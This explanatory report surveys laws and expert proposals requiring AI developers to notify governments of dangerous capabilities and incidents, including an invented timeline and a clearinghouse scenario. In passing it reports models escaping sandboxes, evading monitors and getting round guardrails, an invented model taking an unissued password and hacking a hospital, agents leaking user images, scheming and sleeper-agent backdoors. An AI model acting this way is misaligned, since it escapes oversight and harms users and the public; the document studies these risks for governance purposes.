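# Duties for AI developers to notify governments of dangerous capabilities and critical incidents

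## What there is to report, to whom and when

A notification duty requires a company that builds AI models to tell a government what those models can do or what has gone wrong with them. Such duties are new. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, New York's follows on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Outside these laws, companies have made promises about what they will disclose, and some have briefed US federal agencies on unreleased models.

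These rules mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The US state laws define these models by computation, which is easier to measure than capability. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer.

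### Why developers know first

Developers start testing a model while they are still training it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Internal use began on 24 February, and Anthropic published these findings six weeks later, on 7 April.

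Internal use here means a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the public can use it too. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, count only systems that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that kind of definition because it leaves out public models that developers also use for sensitive work in-house, such as generating training data for a successor.

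Once a model is on sale, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals. Yet the in-house version often has fewer safeguards and wider access. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it edit the company's code or launch training runs.

This period can last much longer than six weeks. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 researchers in that study who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that by November 2026 both companies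 had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates.

Developers also hold the logs, where misuse and failures show up. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers of monitoring. Fast automatic filters screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of the logs pick up failures that the filters missed. These layers miss some incidents, and the survey cites work by Yan and colleagues (2025) on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

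In September 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had got round guardrails, escaped from test environments or tried to avoid monitors. Some came from tests the companies had designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most had caused no known real-world harm, and many were not yet public.

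### Capability notifications and incident reports

Developers use capability notifications to tell a government what a model can do before any harm has occurred, and incident reports to tell it about events that have already happened.

Anthropic's briefings on Mythos are an example of reporting a capability when there has been no attack. Anthropic told senior US officials what the model could do in both attack and defence before any outside organisation received it, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). The discussions included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian infrastructure, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models. An agency that is briefed but cannot use the model has to take the company's description on trust.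 Two weeks after the announcement, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA was still in this position, while the Commerce Department's centre was reportedly testing the model.

In one incident that Mills listed in September 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. A company that tells a government about such a leak is making an incident report.

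*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists dangerous capabilities and incidents separately among the things that developers should report. An incident report shows where safeguards failed, so that others can fix theirs. A capability notification gives officials time to prepare. Biosecurity officials, for example, need that time if a model can help someone make a biological weapon. For that reason, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that companies should disclose such capabilities close to the time they notice them.

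Rules for reporting capabilities are harder to write than rules for reporting incidents. An incident has a date, and often a victim who may speak up. A capability emerges over weeks of testing, the developer decides which results matter, and outsiders may have nothing to notice if the company keeps quiet. The two categories can also overlap. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5% of runs of an experiment in which escape was the only way to solve the task. That result is information about the model, whereas the same escape during ordinary work would be an incident.

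### The design questions

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) names four things that the designers of a reporting system must specify: the events, the information about them, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. Time limits and enforcement matter as much in practice. For AI developers, lawmakers have to settle seven questions:

1. What triggers the duty?
2. Must harm have occurred?
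3. When does the clock start: at the event, at its discovery, or when the company determines that the event is reportable?
4. How long does the clock run?
5. Who receives the report?
6. Who else may see it?
7. What happens if nobody reports?

A duty to report an incident applies when an event fits the definition of one. A duty to report capabilities could be triggered by, for example, the size of a training run, the start of internal use, or release. Release is the easiest of these to observe, but it comes late. The New York State Senate text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer that keeps a model in-house does not have to publish the safety summary required on deployment. Reports can also be due on a fixed schedule. For example, large developers must send New York's regulator a summary of risk from internal use every three months.

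Another possible trigger is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said in advance that it will take further measures. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable severe harm. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. An advantage of thresholds is that the company already tests for them, but they cover only what it thought to write down. Anthropic held Mythos back largely because of the model's hacking skills, and said that its policy on thresholds had not required this. A notification duty based only on that policy might not have covered the ability that worried the company.

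Whether developers must report near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) depends on whether the law's definition of an incident requires harm. The EU AI Act defines a reportable incident by harm that has occurred, while California's and New York's definitions also cover one kind of deceptive behaviour by a model before anyone is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The argument against a broad duty is that it would produce too many reports. If every episode in the companies' current investigations counted, the receiving agency would have tens of thousands of reports to read. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests voluntary reporting, with regulatory credit or protection from liability for firms that take part.

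Deadlines are usually shorter for more dangerous incidents. The same work proposes a range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the least severe, and the actual rules fall roughly within it. California and New York both allow 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the two days start when the company becomes aware of the disruption.

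California chose its Office of Emergency Services to receive reports, New York chose an office within its Department of Financial Services, and the EU chose its AI Office. Kolt and colleagues think any recipient should be able to keep reports confidential, understand them, act on them, and stay independent of the companies. They doubt that a single body will suit every kind of report, and suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own fields.

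California exempts the reports from public records requests but allows officials to forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. CalMatters (2025) reported that these recipients may get a version without the details that a company calls trade secrets. Secrecy makes companies more willing to be frank and keeps useful information from attackers, but it also prevents outside experts from checking the reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists onward sharing and published records of specific incidents among its criteria for judging a country's reporting system.

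If a large developer fails to report, New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the state must first learn of the failure, and Kwon and Casper observe that neither New York's law nor California's contains an independent means of verification. Employees are the most likely source of this information. California protects some employees who come forward, although LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what will happen after the state receives a report.

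### An invented timeline

The dates below belong to an imaginary developer and an imaginary model.

| Date | What happens | What the developer could tell a government |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Training begins | Capability notification: the size of the run and the abilities it expects |
| 2 March | Staff start to use an early version | Capability notification: a new model is in internal use |
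| 16 March | Testers find that the model can break into a well-defended network unaided, which crosses a capability threshold | Capability notification: the test result |
| 13 April | During internal use the model obtains a password that nobody gave it, and a monitor stops it in time | Incident report, if the duty covers near misses |
| 4 May | The company releases the model | Capability notification, seven weeks after the test result |
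| 1 June | A copy of the model, at work on a routine task, breaks into a hospital's computers and disables its booking system | Incident report |

If the duty covers only harmful incidents, the government first hears of this model in June, eleven weeks after the testers learned it could break into networks.

The deadline in June depends on when the clock starts as well as how long it runs. Suppose the break-in meets the legal definition of a reportable incident. An engineer finds it in the logs on 3 June, the hospital confirms what happened on 8 June, and the company's lawyers determine on 24 June that the law applies. A 15-day clock that starts at discovery runs out on 18 June. A 72-hour clock that starts at the lawyers' determination runs out on 27 June, nine days later, because the time between discovery and determination does not count. Whenever the company takes more than twelve days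 after discovery to determine that the law applies, the 72-hour rule gives it longer to report than the 15-day rule.

The wording of New York's law has changed on this point. In December 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quoted a 72-hour limit that ran from the company's determination that an incident had occurred. In the final text, *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), the limit can also run from when the developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. In the example, that is arguably 8 June, so the report would be due on 11 June, a week before the 15-day deadline. The statute joins the two starting points with "or" and does not say that the earlier one governs, but on any other reading the addition would have little effect.

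California's 15-day limit runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", according to the text that CounselStack reproduces. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly described the limit as 15 days from the incident itself, which would make the deadline in the example earlier, on 16 June. If the engineer had not found the break-in until July, that deadline would have passed before anyone at the company knew there was something to report. Counting from discovery has a different weakness, because a company could dispute when it made the discovery. It could argue that on 3 June it had discovered only a strange log entry, and that it did not discover a critical safety incident until its lawyers said it was one.

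## What safety checklists ask developers to disclose

Several people who work on AI safety have published checklists of what a developer should do as it approaches AI able to replace human researchers. The checklists are not binding, and most give only a few lines to disclosure to governments. The rest covers protecting models from theft, controlling their behaviour and deciding how fast to build. Most of the checklists predate the California and New York laws, so they show what people close to the field thought governments should be told when companies had few obligations to tell them anything.

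### Demonstrations and outside judges

*The Checklist* (September 2024) sets out the goals that Anthropic, or a developer like it, would have to meet on the way to broadly superhuman AI. Sam Bowman, who was leading a technical safety research group at Anthropic at the time, wrote it as a personal view. Bowman said that nothing in it was a firm commitment by Anthropic and that most people there would disagree with at least a few major points.

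In Bowman's checklist, policymakers are mainly an audience for what Bowman calls "smoking gun" demonstrations. When researchers see clear evidence that a risk is starting to emerge in real models, Bowman thinks it is worth significant extra work to turn that evidence into a simple, rigorous demonstration that less technical people can follow. Two earlier Anthropic projects serve as examples. Sleeper Agents showed that a model could behave well until a hidden trigger made it misbehave, and the other project studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Both were published openly, so an official who learned of a risk this way would learn of it at the same time as the public.

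Government bodies might also judge safety cases, which are reports giving evidence that a system is safe under certain circumstances. Bowman expected Anthropic to need safety cases for models with near-human autonomy or the potential for catastrophic misuse. The company's board has the final say on whether to release such a model. To make that decision more trustworthy, Bowman suggested that Anthropic commit to deferring to outside organisations, possibly including government bodies, once they had the technical skill. Bowman considered the lack of such organisations the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not directly address. A government body in this role would see details such as test results and the weak points of the safeguards, but only because the company had chosen it as a judge. Bowman set no duty to notify a government and no deadline.

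One passage comes closer to a trigger for disclosure. Bowman wrote that as soon as tests show a model needs stronger protections, Anthropic will probably have to convince third parties that this model and similar ones need them. Bowman did not say whether the third parties included governments. But the need to convince others about similar models is a good reason to tell governments in particular, since a dangerous capability in one company's model is likely to appear soon in its rivals' models, and one developer cannot make the others act.

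Joshua Clymer, a researcher at Redwood Research, made demonstrations a higher priority in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), a playbook for an imaginary developer, Magma, whose only aim is to reduce the risk that AI systems, or people controlling them, seize power from democratic governments. Clymer wrote that until AI speeds up Magma's software research about threefold, the company should put most of its safety effort into preparation, and he listed raising awareness of the risks first. Magma should publish "smoking gun" examples of misalignment, meaning cases in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It should also monitor the AI agents it uses internally so that it can alert others if they turn out to be egregiously misaligned, though Clymer did not specify whom.

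Clymer was more definite about security. Government agencies have spent years breaking into companies and know methods that outsiders do not, so Clymer wanted them involved while Magma was still preparing its defences. Agencies working with a developer in this way would probably learn a lot about its models, but Clymer did not ask Magma to report on its models to them.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a roadmap that Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen drafted in 2026 to advise a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months over its competitors. That is little time for safety work, so the roadmap advises the company to try to gain more. One way is to demonstrate risks and capabilities to other actors, above all the US government, until they are willing to make the sacrifices a delay requires. In an earlier scheme, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*,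 Greenblatt (2025) gave a leading company acting alone two to nine months for safety work, compared with one to three years if the US government secured the time and ten years under strong international cooperation. If those figures are even roughly right, a company gains more time by persuading its government than it could get from its own lead.

A company that wants to persuade officials chooses what evidence to show them and when. It has more reason to show a striking result that supports its case than an ambiguous or embarrassing one. Officials who depend on demonstrations therefore cannot assume that nothing has happened when a company is silent.

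### Scheming, capabilities and catastrophic risks

*What AI companies should do* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), published in October 2024 and also posted on the blog AI Lab Watch, gave more direct instructions. Stein-Perlman described the list as rough and incomplete. It was meant for responsible companies and covered steps that Stein-Perlman considered undemanding enough for them to take even if their competitors did not. For less responsible companies, the demands would focus more on transparency.

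The most emphatic instruction concerns scheming, in which a model acts safe while subtly undermining safety measures to gain power. If a company catches its model scheming, it should "tell everyone" and either pause deployment or go into high alert, switching off risky uses and checking suspicious outputs more strictly. That presumably includes telling governments, although Stein-Perlman did not mention them specifically.

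It is hard to decide what counts as catching a model scheming. Stein-Perlman called direct tests for scheming unreliable, and the answer depends largely on why the model acted as it did. If every attempt to avoid a monitor counts, as some of the episodes under investigation in September 2026 might, "tell everyone" would lead to a very large number of announcements. If a company waits until it can prove that a model was seeking power, it may never announce anything. Full publicity can also weaken monitoring, because some of it works better when its existence is secret, as Stein-Perlman acknowledged in a note about safety research. A confidential report to an agency would avoid that problem, but the list does not mention one.

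On capabilities, the instruction is to inform policymakers. Stein-Perlman added that companies should also tell them about misalignment and scheming once there is better empirical evidence. Neither request specifies a threshold or a date. Anthropic announced Mythos six weeks after first using it internally, and a briefing at any point in that period would have followed the advice.

Stein-Perlman gave a clearer trigger. A company that reaches AGI, which the post defines as AI that can make top human scientists obsolete, should inform the US government and convince it to stop anyone from building wildly superintelligent AI for a while. The delay would give researchers time to make systems trustworthy enough to take over difficult decisions, which Stein-Perlman assumed would take five to ten years. Officials would have to restrict every company in the country and probably press other states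 to do the same. That would be hard to do at short notice, especially for a government that had heard little about capabilities beforehand.

Stein-Perlman also wanted companies to show their risk assessments and deployment plans to external auditors by the time AI could triple the rate of research. The auditors would publish summaries with an overall estimate of the risk. Officials could use these summaries as an independent check on what the company told them directly. Stein-Perlman was unsure, though, how much good this would do if only one company did it.

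*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) contains the recommendation that most resembles a legal duty. It proposes that developers "rapidly disclose to their home governments" any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows because of capabilities developed through AI-accelerated research. This includes what developers observe in models they use only internally. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government. Its authors work at institutions that include Redwood Research, the Safe AI Forum, Shanghai AI Lab, and Fudan and Tsinghua universities.

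Clymer and colleagues' reason is what they call adaptation lag. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities may improve faster than governments can respond. Society can then protect itself better if officials learn of a dangerous capability well before it spreads to malicious or careless users. When they wrote in April 2025, the US and UK testing institutes examined models only before public release and had no way to track models that companies kept in-house. They suggested continuous testing of internal models, along with interviews or surveys of technical staff. Both would give governments some information that had not passed through a company's management.

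The paper ties this recommendation to Threshold Two, which developers reach when AI agents can improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year. The agents must be able to do this with less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training, and with help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. Catastrophic here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The authors want disclosure to be in place by then, though they think developers may never reach the threshold. They also describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The paper is therefore firm about what a developer should report but much less firm about when the practice should begin, and its word "rapidly" could mean a day or a month.

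Read literally, the recommendation also covers only risks from AI-accelerated research. If human researchers built a model without much help from AI, and it turned out to be able to help design a biological weapon, the recommendation would not cover that risk, although a government would have the same need to know. The gap shrinks as AI does more of the research, because nearly every new capability then depends partly on AI-accelerated work. Developers would also report only to their home governments. A Chinese developer would report to China and an American one to the United States, so neither government would learn from these reports what the other country's companies had built.

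These requests do not clearly cover every event in the earlier timeline of the imaginary developer. Stein-Perlman's advice to inform policymakers about capabilities clearly applies to the test result in March. Outsiders would hear of the stolen password in April only if the company regarded it as scheming. The lists by Bowman, Stein-Perlman, and Clymer and colleagues have no item for incidents as such, so a government would hear of the hospital break-in in June only if the company saw it as evidence of a new capability or of misalignment.

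Experts surveyed for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) had the opposite emphasis, supporting incident reporting more strongly than notifying governments before deployment. Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked them to rate their agreement with a series of practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Reporting safety incidents averaged 1.72, close to the 1.90 for assessing risks before deployment, which nearly everyone supported. Notifying a state actor before deployment averaged 0.90, with much more disagreement among respondents, and notifying other labs averaged 0.44. The experts may have found incident reports easier to endorse because such reports are familiar from aviation and medicine.

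### When a company should approach a government

In *What AI companies can do today to help*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) advised AI companies to work out in advance how they would handle high-stakes situations. For example, they would decide whom to notify if they came to believe they were building very powerful and dangerous models, and when and how to approach the government. He thought companies should make commitments about such situations, but generally non-binding ones, because the future is hard to predict in enough detail.

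The same article argues that companies should generally not try to make governments pay more attention to AI. A company could follow this advice and still plan to call the government in an emergency, but officials who have paid little attention to AI may not know what to do with the call. A reader named Sam Ward objected that governments have at least some incentive to protect the public, whereas corporations, from the East India Company to tobacco companies, have a long record of ignoring the harm they do to others. Karnofsky saw some truth in this but replied that premature government involvement had large downsides too. In a follow-up article on Cold Takes, *How major governments can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky wrote that he was "honestly nervous" about most of the ways governments could get involved at that time, partly because so little was known about what the key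 situations would look like.

Karnofsky's other list from 2023, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, does not mention developers notifying governments. It relies on standards that companies would first adopt voluntarily. Under these standards, a company whose model seemed able to copy itself and survive outside the company's control would not deploy it, or train a much larger one, without strong assurances. These would include a security test by outsiders and a public explanation of why the company believed the model was aligned, with a period for comments. Karnofsky hoped that governments would later take over the standards and authorise the auditors. Officials would then get their information through inspections by a regulator.

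By 2026 some authors were asking for far more than notification. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario, presented as a recommendation, in which the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* approves of one part of the scenario, an extreme form of openness. Roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Rules about when to notify a government would be unnecessary because the government could look for itself. Companies would also lose most of their trade secrets, so it is hard to imagine one volunteering for this alone.

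### What telling the government costs a developer

In the comments under Stein-Perlman's post, a user called Orpheus16 wanted companies to tell governments about dangerous capabilities, forecast when new ones would arrive and agree to be questioned by officials. Stein-Perlman replied that a company which knows it is responsible may reasonably decide against some of this, because some forms of transparency have drawbacks. Orpheus16 answered that no existing company deserved so much trust, and that reporting capabilities relevant to national security would be fairly easy because companies already planned to collect most of the information. Orpheus16 thought the main drawback was that a government might decide to regulate AI if it understood the dangers people in the industry expected from it.

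Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the later roadmap, thought this was the wrong drawback to worry about. Greenblatt argued that informing one part of the government takes little staff time and mostly makes the government more aware, which is probably good. But companies like to keep their options open, and an aware government could do other things they would dislike, such as merging them into a national programme to advance capabilities faster. Orpheus16 then raised the risk of leaks but doubted that leaked test results or forecasts would do much damage. By the end, Orpheus16 still saw regulation as the main drawback, though with less confidence. Both favoured telling the government more but disagreed about what a company stood to lose by it.

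The claim that the data already exist is well supported for capability tests, because developers already run them and forwarding a result takes little work. Explaining a result takes more, since an official without technical training may learn little from a table of scores. Bowman expected a convincing demonstration to take significant extra work. The claim is weakest for incidents, because someone has to read the existing logs and decide which ones matter before the developer has anything useful to send. The continuous testing of internal models that Clymer and colleagues suggest would also be new work for any company that now tests only at set points.

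Companies' behaviour since 2024 suggests that regulation is less of a deterrent than Orpheus16 supposed. In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which calls for federal institutions able to evaluate frontier systems and identify emerging risks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan would write the substance of state laws, including California's and New York's, into federal law and then override the states. A company that wanted to avoid all regulation would be unlikely to propose this, though it may have commercial reasons to prefer one set of federal rules to many state ones. Supporting general rules is also much easier than handing over a test result that might lead an official to delay next month's release. That kind of regulation is still against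 the developer's interests, though for the public it may be the whole purpose of the report. Stein-Perlman's plan for AGI, for example, depends on the government restricting what companies build.

The damage from a leak depends on what the company sends. A company can notify a government that its model can break into networks without sending the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the methods used to train it. Another commenter, Nathan Helm-Burger, described a case in which this would not work. If a researcher found a way to make training a million times more efficient, a few thousand dollars would buy a model as capable as one that cost billions. The discovery itself would be the danger, and a useful warning would have to hint at it. Bowman pointed out that such findings often fit into a few sentences, which makes them very hard to protect. Even reporting only a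 model's capabilities may be less harmless than Orpheus16 thought, because Clymer's playbook lists the knowledge that a powerful model exists among the things that push competitors to hurry. These risks don't rule out reporting, but they are a good argument for sending short reports to a few cleared officials.

A national programme is the hardest prospect to assess because it has not happened. Two years after the exchange, the leading American developers are still separate private companies, even though Anthropic has briefed senior officials on Mythos. This is weak evidence that they will stay separate, since the temptation to merge them would be greatest once AI could replace top scientists. The idea is not fanciful. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and the first safety feature it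 proposes is a requirement to report at regular intervals and in response to other triggers. People inside a government project would still have to tell their superiors what they had found, so a merger would move the reporting problem inside the government without solving it.

Secrecy may not protect a company from a merger either, because officials can see what its public models do and draw their own conclusions. But a developer can influence the content of the warning. Karnofsky worried that people who hear about powerful AI grasp most easily that it is powerful, and conclude that they should be the ones to build it. A report that covers only impressive capabilities invites that reaction, while one that also describes how the model misbehaves and how poorly its developer can control it gives officials a reason to slow down.

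These disadvantages are all greatest for a company that discloses alone. Orpheus16 thought a company that reported voluntarily could help the others by proving that reporting is workable, which would make it easier for a government to require it of everyone. A legal duty would remove the problem of going first, because rivals would have to report too. But it would not prevent leaks, and it would make the government better informed about every developer at once, which Greenblatt thought companies might fear.

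### The recommendations compared

A dash means that the author gives no timing.

| Checklist | What to disclose | Trigger | Timing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, advice to companies (2023) | That the company may be building very powerful, dangerous models | The company comes to believe this | For the company to plan in advance | For the company to decide; at some point, the government |
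| Karnofsky, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023) | Why the company believes its model is aligned; nothing specifically for governments | The model seems able to copy itself and survive on its own | Before deployment or a large increase in scale | Auditors and the public |
| Schuett and colleagues, expert survey (2023) | A planned deployment | Deployment | Before it | A state actor |
| Bowman, *The Checklist* (2024) | Clear demonstrations of a risk | Evidence that the risk is emerging in real models | — | Policymakers, among others |
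| Bowman, *The Checklist* (2024) | Safety cases | Near-human autonomy or potential for catastrophic misuse | Before major decisions such as deployment | Outside judges, possibly government bodies |
| Stein-Perlman (2024) | Scheming | The company catches it | — | "Everyone" |
| Stein-Perlman (2024) | Capabilities; later, misalignment and scheming risk | For misalignment and scheming, better evidence | — | Policymakers |
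| Stein-Perlman (2024) | That AGI exists | AI can make top human scientists obsolete | Before anyone builds wildly superintelligent AI | US government |
| Clymer and colleagues (2025) | Potentially catastrophic risks, including from internal models | The risk emerges or grows through AI-accelerated research | "Rapidly" | Home government |
| Clymer, *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) | Examples of misalignment | Egregious misalignment, for sounding the alarm | — | The public; no duty to notify a government |
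| Greenblatt and Larsen, roadmap (2026) | Demonstrations of risks and capabilities | The need for more time | Throughout, especially once AI triples research labour | Governments, above all the US |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* (2026) | Nearly everything AI researchers can see | None needed | Continuous | Everyone |

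## Reporting systems proposed by researchers

Most of the checklists call for developers to report information to a government but don't specify which office should receive it or what that office should do next. AI governance researchers have worked on those details. One design from 2024 sorts information by who should see it, and another traces how a warning about a capability would pass through the US government. A later study looks for lessons in how nine other industries report accidents.

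### Who should see what

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, divide the information developers would report into three categories. Only the government would receive information about development and deployment, such as the design of models in training, the data and computing power they use, and their expected uses. The government, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks and harms, including safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses. The same three groups would receive information about mitigations, including how the developer aligns its models, how it screens staff and customers, and when those procedures have failed.

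An appendix on cybersecurity gives examples of what developers would report only to officials and what they would share more widely. Only officials would learn which data centres train a model and which known flaws remain in the software the developer uses. Officials, rival developers and experts would all learn if the model can turn a software flaw into a working attack or copy itself. If someone misused the model, rival developers would receive a description of the misuse, but not the model's architecture or training methods.

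Officials could respond by asking for further tests or writing rules for the reported risks. Other developers could revise their safety policies, emergency plans and customer checks. The experts would advise the government on what to ask developers for, especially in fields where it has few specialists.

Under a rule that Kolt and colleagues call reciprocity, developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. The rule is meant to reward companies for joining and to stop others from benefiting for free. But the company with the most capable models would have the most to report and the least to learn from its rivals. A careless developer that stayed out would also not receive the warnings, though it may need them most.

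The categories also overlap. A new alignment technique can make a model both safer and more useful, so it is unclear whether rivals should be told about it. Kolt and colleagues do not offer a precise rule, and they leave open when reports should be due. The deadline could be a fixed number of days before or after deployment, or the point when a model crosses a capability threshold, which they think may be harder to define.

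If the system were voluntary, companies could pay a deposit and get it back in instalments for as long as they took part in good faith. If it were compulsory, the law could punish false or negligent reports.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, focus on dangerous capabilities, including those that could also help defenders. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. They base their proposal on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a computer security practice in which whoever finds a flaw in a program privately tells the people who can fix it, and the public hears about it later.

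People who discover a dangerous capability are the "finders". Most would be developers, but outside testers, academics and government evaluators could also report. Employees would have their own protected channel. All reports would go to one "coordinator", preferably a government office, which would sort them and pass the important ones to "defenders" who can reduce the danger. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies, and firms such as cloud providers and makers of synthetic DNA.

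A lead agency would run a standing group of defenders for each kind of threat. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively chose CISA for cyberattacks and the health department for biological weapons. No existing agency was clearly responsible for models that act autonomously in dangerous ways, so the coordinator would handle those itself.

They estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to process 100 to 1,000 reports, mostly from five to ten companies.

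Reports would leave out model architecture, training data and training techniques, because thieves could use them to build a competing system. Kolt and colleagues want the government to have much of this information. Agencies rarely need it to respond to a capability that already exists, but it would help officials anticipate what the next model will be able to do. A government that wanted to do both could ask for short warnings from the clearinghouse and a separate, more secure briefing on future training runs.

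### One report from discovery to repair

The following case is invented, but it follows the procedure of O'Brien and colleagues and resembles a scenario in their paper.

Partway through a training run, testers give a new model the source code of a file-transfer program that hospitals, banks and water companies all use. Earlier models found no flaws in it. Over a weekend, the new model finds eleven previously unknown flaws and writes working attacks for three of them without help. The testers repeat the experiment to rule out a fluke, and the company tightens security around the model.

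Two days later, the company reports to the coordinator. O'Brien and colleagues want a reporting deadline but do not set one. They point to a US law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report cyber incidents. The company's report identifies the model and lists every dangerous-capability test the company has run on it, with the results, so the company cannot send only favorable ones. It also states the computing power used in training and the company's plans for limiting the risk.

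The coordinator then decides how urgent the report is. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting a system that CISA uses to sort software flaws into levels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act", based on how much damage an attack could do and how easily an attacker could automate it. This model worked alone on a program used almost everywhere, so the coordinator chooses "Act" and sends the report to the group that CISA leads. "Track" might have been enough if the model had needed an expert's guidance at each step.

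CISA runs the test itself and confirms the result. It also alerts the National Security Council, which coordinates the federal response to emergencies, because an attack on hospitals could put hundreds of lives at risk.

The people who maintain the program now need the details of the eleven flaws. They write corrections and release an update, which the hospitals and water companies install. The details stay private until most users have had time to install the update.

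In the scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, the fix repairs only one program, and other developers will probably have similar models before long. Federal agencies therefore ask the company to use its model to find flaws in other software that essential services depend on, and they test rival models for the same ability. A year later, a hostile state builds a comparable model and attacks American infrastructure, but the attack has little effect because defenders have already fixed the major flaws.

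This outcome depends on attackers not knowing about the capability, or not having access to a model that has it, during repairs. It also depends on the agency being able to run the model, which CISA at first could not do with Mythos. A model may also find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them and users can install the fixes. The early warning would then produce a long list of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal.

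In a second scenario, academics discover that an AI tool can design viruses that evade the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. The defenders respond by improving screening, limiting who may use the tool and working on vaccines. Biological threats can't be fixed with a software update, and much of this work would take far longer than correcting a program.

### Lessons from nine other industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares US reporting systems along seven dimensions. The systems cover nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Designers of an AI reporting system face a choice on each of the same dimensions.

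| Dimension | Options | Example from another industry |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from mistakes, or holding companies accountable | Aviation's best-known voluntary system is for learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Farm workers, doctors and poison centres all supply information about pesticides |
| Type of incident | Safety, security, rights | Most safety systems do not accept reports of rights violations |
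| How far the risk has developed | A flaw, a flaw exposed to the outside world, a near miss, harm | Nuclear power and aviation appear to accept both flaws and incidents |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Aviation reports lose their identifying details |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit, regulatory action | An independent board investigates transport accidents but cannot regulate |

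A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. People are less willing to admit a mistake to an office that can fine them for it, so a system built for learning tends to promise confidentiality and avoid punishment, while one built for accountability tends to do the opposite. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both goals, and suggest that a government that wants both may need more than one system.

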